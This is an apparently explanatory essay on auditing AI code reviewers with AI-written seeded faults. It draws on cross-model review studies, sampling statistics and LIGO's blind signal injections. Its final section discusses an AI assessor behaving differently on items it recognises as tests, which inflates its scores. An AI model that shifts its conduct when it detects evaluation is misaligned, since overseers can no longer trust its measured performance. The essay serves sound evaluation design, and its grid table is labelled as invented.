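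Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used two models as both writers and reviewers, but the faults were accidental rather than seeded. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent contest problems, then reviewed both sets without running the code. The reviewer had to return a final program, so the experiment measured repair rather than detection.

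| Drafts | Claude as reviewer | Codex as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 33 faulty drafts by Codex | fixed 26 (79%) | fixed 21 (64%) |
| 10 faulty drafts by Claude | fixed 3 (30%) | fixed 3 (30%) |
| 83 correct drafts by Codex | broke 5 (6%) | broke 6 (7%) |
| 106 correct drafts by Claude | broke 3 (3%) | broke 13 (12%) |

Claude fixed more of Codex's faulty drafts than Codex did. Codex may overlook faults in its own work, or Claude may be better at repair. Claude's faulty drafts could help decide between these explanations, but there are only ten, and a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. Each model broke a smaller share of its own correct drafts than of the other's, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that models favour work similar to their own, though the counts are small.

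There seems to be no published study that pairs each of several fault-writers with each of several assessors and compares the results on seeded faults with those on real faults. The studies of correlated errors show that models often fail on the same items. They do not show that a model overlooks the same kinds of fault when reviewing that it leaves out when writing, and the calculation depends on that link. Some inflation is reasonable to expect when the two models are similar, but its size is unknown, and for some pairs it may be zero or negative.

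### A grid of fault-writers and assessors

A company can look for the effect in its own code by asking models from several families to write faults in the same programs, with the same instructions and filters, and giving all the faults to assessors from those families. It also gives the assessors recent real faults, preferably from after the models' training, so that the assessors can't recall the fixes. The detection rates below are invented.

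| Assessor | Faults by A | Faults by B | Faults by C | Recent real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 90% | 60% |

If the company tested each assessor only on faults written by its own model family, A and C would tie at 90%. The full grid shows that their scores are high for different reasons. C writes easy faults, since every assessor scores 20 percentage points higher on C's faults than on B's, so assessor C has no special advantage on its own family's faults.

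A's faults aren't easy, because B and C find only 70% of them. Assessor A finds 30 points more of A's faults than of B's, while the other assessors find the same share of each. The advantage on its own family's faults is therefore

(90 − 60) − (70 − 70) = 30 points.

Everywhere else, A is 10 points behind the other two, including on real faults.

Every assessor also finds a smaller share of the real faults than of any seeded set. The gap is 10 points even for B's faults, which are the hardest seeded set for A and at least as hard as any other for B and C. Either all three fault-writers write faults that are too easy, or they all leave out kinds that all three assessors find hard. The seeded part of the grid can't reveal this problem, because it can look perfectly balanced even if the families share a blind spot.

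A grid needs a lot of faults. If the four rates in the calculation are treated as independent, the 95% interval around A's 30-point advantage runs from about 6 to 54 points with 50 faults from each fault-writer, and from about 18 to 42 with 200.

Repeated runs on the same faults cannot replace a larger set of faults. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran four review set-ups three times each on eight cases with planted defects. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. The difference appeared significant when Kwon treated the runs as independent (p = 0.017), but was not significant when Kwon counted the eight cases instead (p = 0.0625). In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and set-up, the reviewer either found the defect all three times or missed it all three times.

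Some repeats are still useful for measuring how much results vary by chance. In the first round, two of Kwon's set-ups used identical prompts, but one found 15 of 24 defects and the other found 20. A company that ran each combination only once could mistake a difference like that for a family effect. The company should also give every assessor the same correct programs to compare their false-alarm rates.

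If the company already uses assessor A to review its code, the real faults that reach users are mostly ones that A missed, so testing A on them will make it look worse than it is. The company should include the real faults that A caught during review, or collect faults from projects that none of the assessors has reviewed. If models write much of its code, the company should also report the models' accidental faults separately from people's, because an assessor may share the misconceptions that caused one group but not the other.

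## What an auditor can trust without trusting the AI

If an AI reviewer needs testing before anyone relies on it, so does the AI that writes the faults for the test. This regress of trust can make the test seem to move the problem instead of solving it.

1. An AI assessor deserves trust only if someone has measured how well it finds faults.
2. The measure is a set of faults that another AI wrote and labelled.
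3. A set of faults deserves trust only if someone has measured the AI that made it.
4. Measuring that AI takes faults made by yet another AI, and so on without end, so no AI assessor ever earns trust.

The argument applies equally well to human reviewers, since whoever examines a reviewer would need examining too. Yet companies do learn which of their engineers are good reviewers, so at least one premise must be wrong or too strong.

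Premise 1 is too strong for some of what an assessor produces. Suppose a reviewer flags a change and attaches a failing test whose expected result matches the specification. An engineer can run the test without knowing anything about the reviewer's record. But if the reviewer flags nothing, the engineer has no test to run. The main reason to believe an unflagged change is sound is that the reviewer usually flags faulty ones, and only a measurement can show that.

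Premise 2 describes a common practice that companies can partly avoid. The Airbnb researchers used confirmed security flaws instead of AI-written faults, but they had fewer than 50 for each test. AI-written faults are plentiful, so most auditors will want to use some.

Premise 3 is false because it assumes that we can trust a product only if we trust its maker. If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, we can check by multiplying, without knowing how they got the answer. Similarly, a fault-writer can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if someone checks each fault and discards the bad ones. How much this helps depends on which claims about a fault an auditor can check without relying on a model.

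### What running the programs proves

A test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant proves that the two behave differently, whoever wrote them. The auditor still relies on the compiler, the test runner and the computer, but these are ordinary tools long used for other purposes. The auditor should also repeat the test to rule out random failures. Even a repeatable failure can mislead. Mahmud removed six hardware modules because they failed only through quirks of the simulation.

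Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, argue that it is easier to make guarantees about tests from a language model than about other code it writes. Adding a test to a suite can't reduce what the suite already catches, whereas adding other code can easily break something. This is right about detection, but an added test can still do harm if it treats buggy behavior as correct.

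Running tests settles only one of the claims that an auditor might want to make about seeded faults.

| Claim | Can running tests prove it? | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The mutant behaves differently from the original | Yes | None needed |
| The original is correct | No | A specification, or expected results worked out without looking at the code |
| A mutant that survives every test is faulty | No | An input that separates it from the original, and a specification or expert to decide which version is right |
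| The fault matters | No | Expert judgement, past and later incidents |
| The set resembles real faults | No | Recent real faults, later incidents |

The post function shows why the original's correctness needs separate evidence. A test with a blocked stranger and a public post proves that the blocked-user mutant lets in someone whom the original keeps out. But if the social network's written policy is that a block stops messages and leaves public posts visible to everyone, the mutant handles this case correctly and the original doesn't. A reviewer that flagged the mutant would then get credit for a wrong answer. The test gives the same results whatever the policy is, so an auditor can tell which version is at fault only by checking the policy.

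Many test generators assume the existing version of the code is correct, which Harman and colleagues call the regression oracle. An auditor who takes the originals from production code without checking them makes the same assumption.

Whether a fault matters is harder to settle. An expert can say whether users would be upset that blocked strangers can read their public posts, but experts disagree. Incidents provide firmer evidence that a kind of fault does harm, but they come late. The lack of an incident doesn't show that a fault is harmless, because the conditions that trigger it may not have come up yet.

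Checking seeded faults one at a time can't establish that they resemble real faults, because resemblance is a property of the whole set. A set of 1,000 genuine and serious faults might include none of the misunderstandings behind a company's worst outages, and nobody could discover that by inspecting those faults.

### The experimenters' regress

Physicists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, and the sociologist Harry Collins built a well-known argument on it. In 1969, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. His detector was a large aluminium bar that would vibrate when a wave passed. Feiten's seminar slides on Collins's work, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, put Weber's claim at about seven signals a day, far more than theorists thought possible. Six other experiments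 found no signals.

Those six results count against Weber only if the detectors worked. A working detector is one that gives the right answer, and the physicists disagreed about what the right answer was. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

Calibration is one way to break the circle. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and confirmed that their detectors registered them. Weber's method of analysis couldn't find such pulses. Collins objected that calibration assumes the substitute signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one. An electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One physicist rejected the pulses for this reason and tried to produce a better substitute with a small rotating bar. Collins says Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the calibration.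 Collins thinks calibration broke the circle only because it limited how the physicists were willing to interpret the results.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, that the critics had done much more than calibrate. They exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. Weber suggested that real waves might produce longer pulses, which his own method would detect better. The critics tried his method on their data, searched for long pulses, and still found nothing. Weber also admitted to a programming error that created false matches between his two detectors, and he had reported matches between recordings that were actually made four hours apart. There is no formal rule for how many such errors discredit a result, but Franklin considers the rejection of Weber's claim a reasoned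 judgement. Collins answers that he never called the critics irrational.

Much of Franklin's evidence doesn't depend on the substitute signal. Someone who doubted the calibration pulses would still have to explain the programming error and the four-hour gap. An auditor can likewise combine checks that have different weaknesses.

The encyclopedia entry also gives the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument for why such combinations work. If the same pattern of dots in a cell appears under an ordinary microscope and an electron microscope, the dots are probably real, because two such different instruments are unlikely to produce the same false pattern. Two language models are a weaker combination than two kinds of microscope because they often make the same mistakes. A failing test and an engineer's reading of the specification are a better combination than two language models.

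### Fake signals at LIGO

Later gravitational-wave researchers used simulated signals to test their own judgement as well as their equipment. LIGO's detectors, in Washington state and Louisiana, measure tiny changes in the lengths of their two 4 km arms. Staff can imitate a wave by moving a mirror at the end of an arm. They normally mark these "injections" in the data, but in a blind injection a small team adds the signal secretly.

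*All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes one such exercise, in which there might have been no fake signals at all and the analysts didn't know whether there were any. Analysts who know that there is at least one signal have a reason to keep adjusting their methods until they find something.

The exercises also tested the rules for discarding data. In one case, a data-quality check vetoed a fake signal because ground vibration was high at the Louisiana site. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the researchers would probably have pursued such a candidate by ruling out the vibration as its cause.

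The best-known blind injection reached the detectors on 16 September 2010. According to LIGO's account, hundreds of scientists spent the next six months analysing it. They calculated that noise would produce a match this good about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

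The analysts found the signal, but their description of it differed from what the injection team had intended because the injection contained two errors. The team had meant to simulate a black hole merging with a neutron star, but the analysts identified two merging black holes in a different part of the sky, in the direction of Canis Major. The injection software had used an outdated model of the wave, and a sign error at one detector had changed the signal's apparent position. Once the scientists allowed for both errors, their analysis gave the right details. The envelope recorded what the team had intended to inject, which differed from what it had injected. A fault-writer's label has the same weakness, since a model can describe a fault that it never put into the code.

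One successful detection shows that the process can work but gives little evidence of how often it would. To measure that, LIGO uses software to add many simulated signals directly to the data. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, explain that the physical injections are a check on the software ones. An auditor can do something similar by measuring an assessor on many AI-written faults and checking the result against a few real faults.

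### How far the comparison holds

A seeded fault substitutes for a real fault much as a calibration pulse substitutes for a gravitational wave. Either measurement is valid only if the detector responds to the substitute as it would to the real thing. Mills's formula assumes this of seeded faults.

Software companies have plenty of confirmed real faults, so an auditor can compare how often an assessor detects seeded faults and real ones, as Mahmud did on 42 hardware designs. Weber's critics could not make this kind of comparison in the 1970s because nobody had a confirmed gravitational wave to compare with the pulses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin considers the gravitational-wave dispute atypical because in most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate.

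Collins himself accepts that a clear outside criterion can break the circle. In another of his case studies, a physicist struggled to build a copy of a laser, but no one doubted what success would look like, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. A failing test is a similarly public criterion for software, at least for whether two programs differ. Essays and scientific papers often have no criterion this clear, so an audit of a model that reviews them has to rely more on expert judgement.

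Collins's argument still holds for faults that nobody ever discovers. No collection of real faults includes them, so no comparison can show whether the seeded faults resemble them.

Moving one of LIGO's mirrors doesn't exactly reproduce the effect of a passing gravitational wave, but Biwer and colleagues say that physicists understand the difference well and that it matters only at high frequencies. Software auditors have no theory that predicts how much easier a seeded fault is to find than a real one, so they have to measure the difference for each assessor and each kind of code, and measure it again when either changes.

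### An audit procedure

The following procedure limits how much an auditor has to take on an AI's word.

1. **Use several fault-writers.** At least one should come from a different model family than the assessor, to reduce the effect of shared blind spots. People or fixed rules should write some of the faults too.
2. **Rerun the tests.** The auditor should run every test that supposedly separates a mutant from its original, instead of accepting the fault-writer's report that it does.
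3. **Hide some of the faults in ordinary work.** The assessor's developers shouldn't know how many there are or where they are.
4. **Check a random sample of labels by hand.** The checker needs the specification and shouldn't see the assessor's verdicts.
5. **Keep a reserve of recent real faults.** Nobody should use these to prompt a fault-writer or to tune the assessor.
6. **Publish what each claim rests on.** The report should identify the claims that depend on AI judgement alone.

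Faults hidden in ordinary work could reach users, so one person outside the team needs a complete list of them and a way to block each one before release. LIGO needed similar records in September 2015, when its detectors picked up what proved to be the first real gravitational wave. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) describes how scientists who remembered the fake signal planted in 2010 doubted assurances that this one wasn't also fake. They checked the channel that records injections and found none. The engineers whose work is involved should also agree beforehand, as LIGO's analysts did.

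### How many labels to check

Suppose an auditor picks 60 seeded faults at random from a large set, and an engineer finds that all 60 are genuine. If 5% of the labels in the set were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, or 4.6%.

If more than 5% were wrong, the chance would be lower still. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the labels are wrong. For a sample of *n* labels with no errors, the exact limit is

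1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

This gives 4.9% for 60 labels. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 299 labels without an error. If the engineer finds one wrong label among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%. (These are one-sided limits, since only the highest plausible error rate matters here. The two-sided intervals that Mahmud reports would put the limit for a clean sample of 60 at 6%.)

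The calculation assumes that the engineer notices every wrong label. If the engineer would notice only half of them, the error rate could be almost 10% even if the sample is clean. The calculation also applies only to the set as a whole. If three fault-writers contributed equally and the sample contains 20 faults from each, up to 14% of any one writer's labels could be wrong. Bad labels can cluster in one writer's work, as they did for one of the code generators in Mahmud's benchmark, so the engineer needs to check 60 labels from each fault-writer to make the same claim about each.

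The limit on wrong labels also gives a range for the assessor's score. Suppose an assessor flags 900 of 1,000 seeded faults, and as many as 50 of the 1,000 are harmless changes. If the assessor flagged all 50, it found 850 of the 950 genuine faults, or 89.5%. If it passed all 50, it found 900 of the 950, or 94.7%. In either case, the measured 90% is within five percentage points of the true score.

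But those 50 could be half of the reviewer's 100 apparent misses, so anyone who wants to learn from the misses should read all 100. They should also check a similar number of flagged items, because correcting only the misses can only raise the score.

### What the published result should state

Suppose the same company also tests the reviewer on a reserve of 50 recent real faults, and the reviewer finds 30. That is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. The interval is wide but well below 90%, so the reviewer's 90% rate on seeded faults doesn't carry over to these real ones.

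| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 mutants behave differently from their originals | Tests that the auditor reran |
| At most about 5% of the mutants are harmless | An engineer's reading of 60 random mutants against the specification |
| The reviewer flags 90% of the seeded faults | A count |
| The reviewer's explanations identify the right fault | AI judgement alone |
| The reviewer finds between 45% and 74% of recent real faults | 50 faults that engineers had confirmed |
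| The seeded faults cover the mistakes most likely to happen in this code | AI judgement alone |

The auditor can improve the evidence about explanations by having an engineer check a random sample of them. Sampling the seeded faults won't improve the evidence about coverage, because the sample can't contain the kinds of fault that are missing from the set. The auditor would need to compare the set with the company's incident records, or leave the claim about coverage out.

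The reserve of seeded faults becomes less useful once developers adjust the reviewer to find the ones it missed, so the company has to keep adding new faults and should limit how often it reports results on the old ones.

### Assessors that recognise a test

An assessor may behave differently on items it can identify as tests, even without any intention to deceive. Seeded faults might tend to come in changes that are unusually small or lack the usual discussion between programmers, and a model could have learned to examine such changes more closely. Its test score may then overstate how well it performs on ordinary work.

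One way for auditors to check whether seeded faults stand out is to mix them with ordinary changes and ask people, or other models, to pick them out. If they do better than chance, the assessor being tested might too. A result no better than chance is only weak evidence that the faults blend in, because the assessor may notice something the others missed.

An auditor can also split a batch of seeded faults at random, putting half in a declared test and hiding the rest in ordinary work. The two halves should then differ in difficulty only by chance. If the assessor finds 90% of the faults in the declared test and 60% of the hidden ones, the setting is probably affecting its behaviour. Ordinary work may simply contain more distractions, but the 60% is still the better guide to how the assessor performs in use. If the rates are similar, the assessor may treat the two settings alike, or it may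 recognise that the hidden faults are seeded too.

LIGO's scientists knew that any strong signal might be a test. Weinstein recalls the temptation to assume that the 2010 signal was fake and get some sleep, but also says the possibility of a fake gave every scientist a reason to question their first belief. One participant recalls in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* that they worked as hard as they ever had. The scientists couldn't tell a fake signal from a real one, so any care or suspicion the exercise produced applied to both.

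The assessor can know that it is being tested, as long as it can't tell which items are tests. If it becomes more careful because any change might contain a planted fault, it will be more careful with real faults too. That benefit could disappear once the assessor can tell that testing has stopped, so the company should keep planting faults for as long as it relies on the score.
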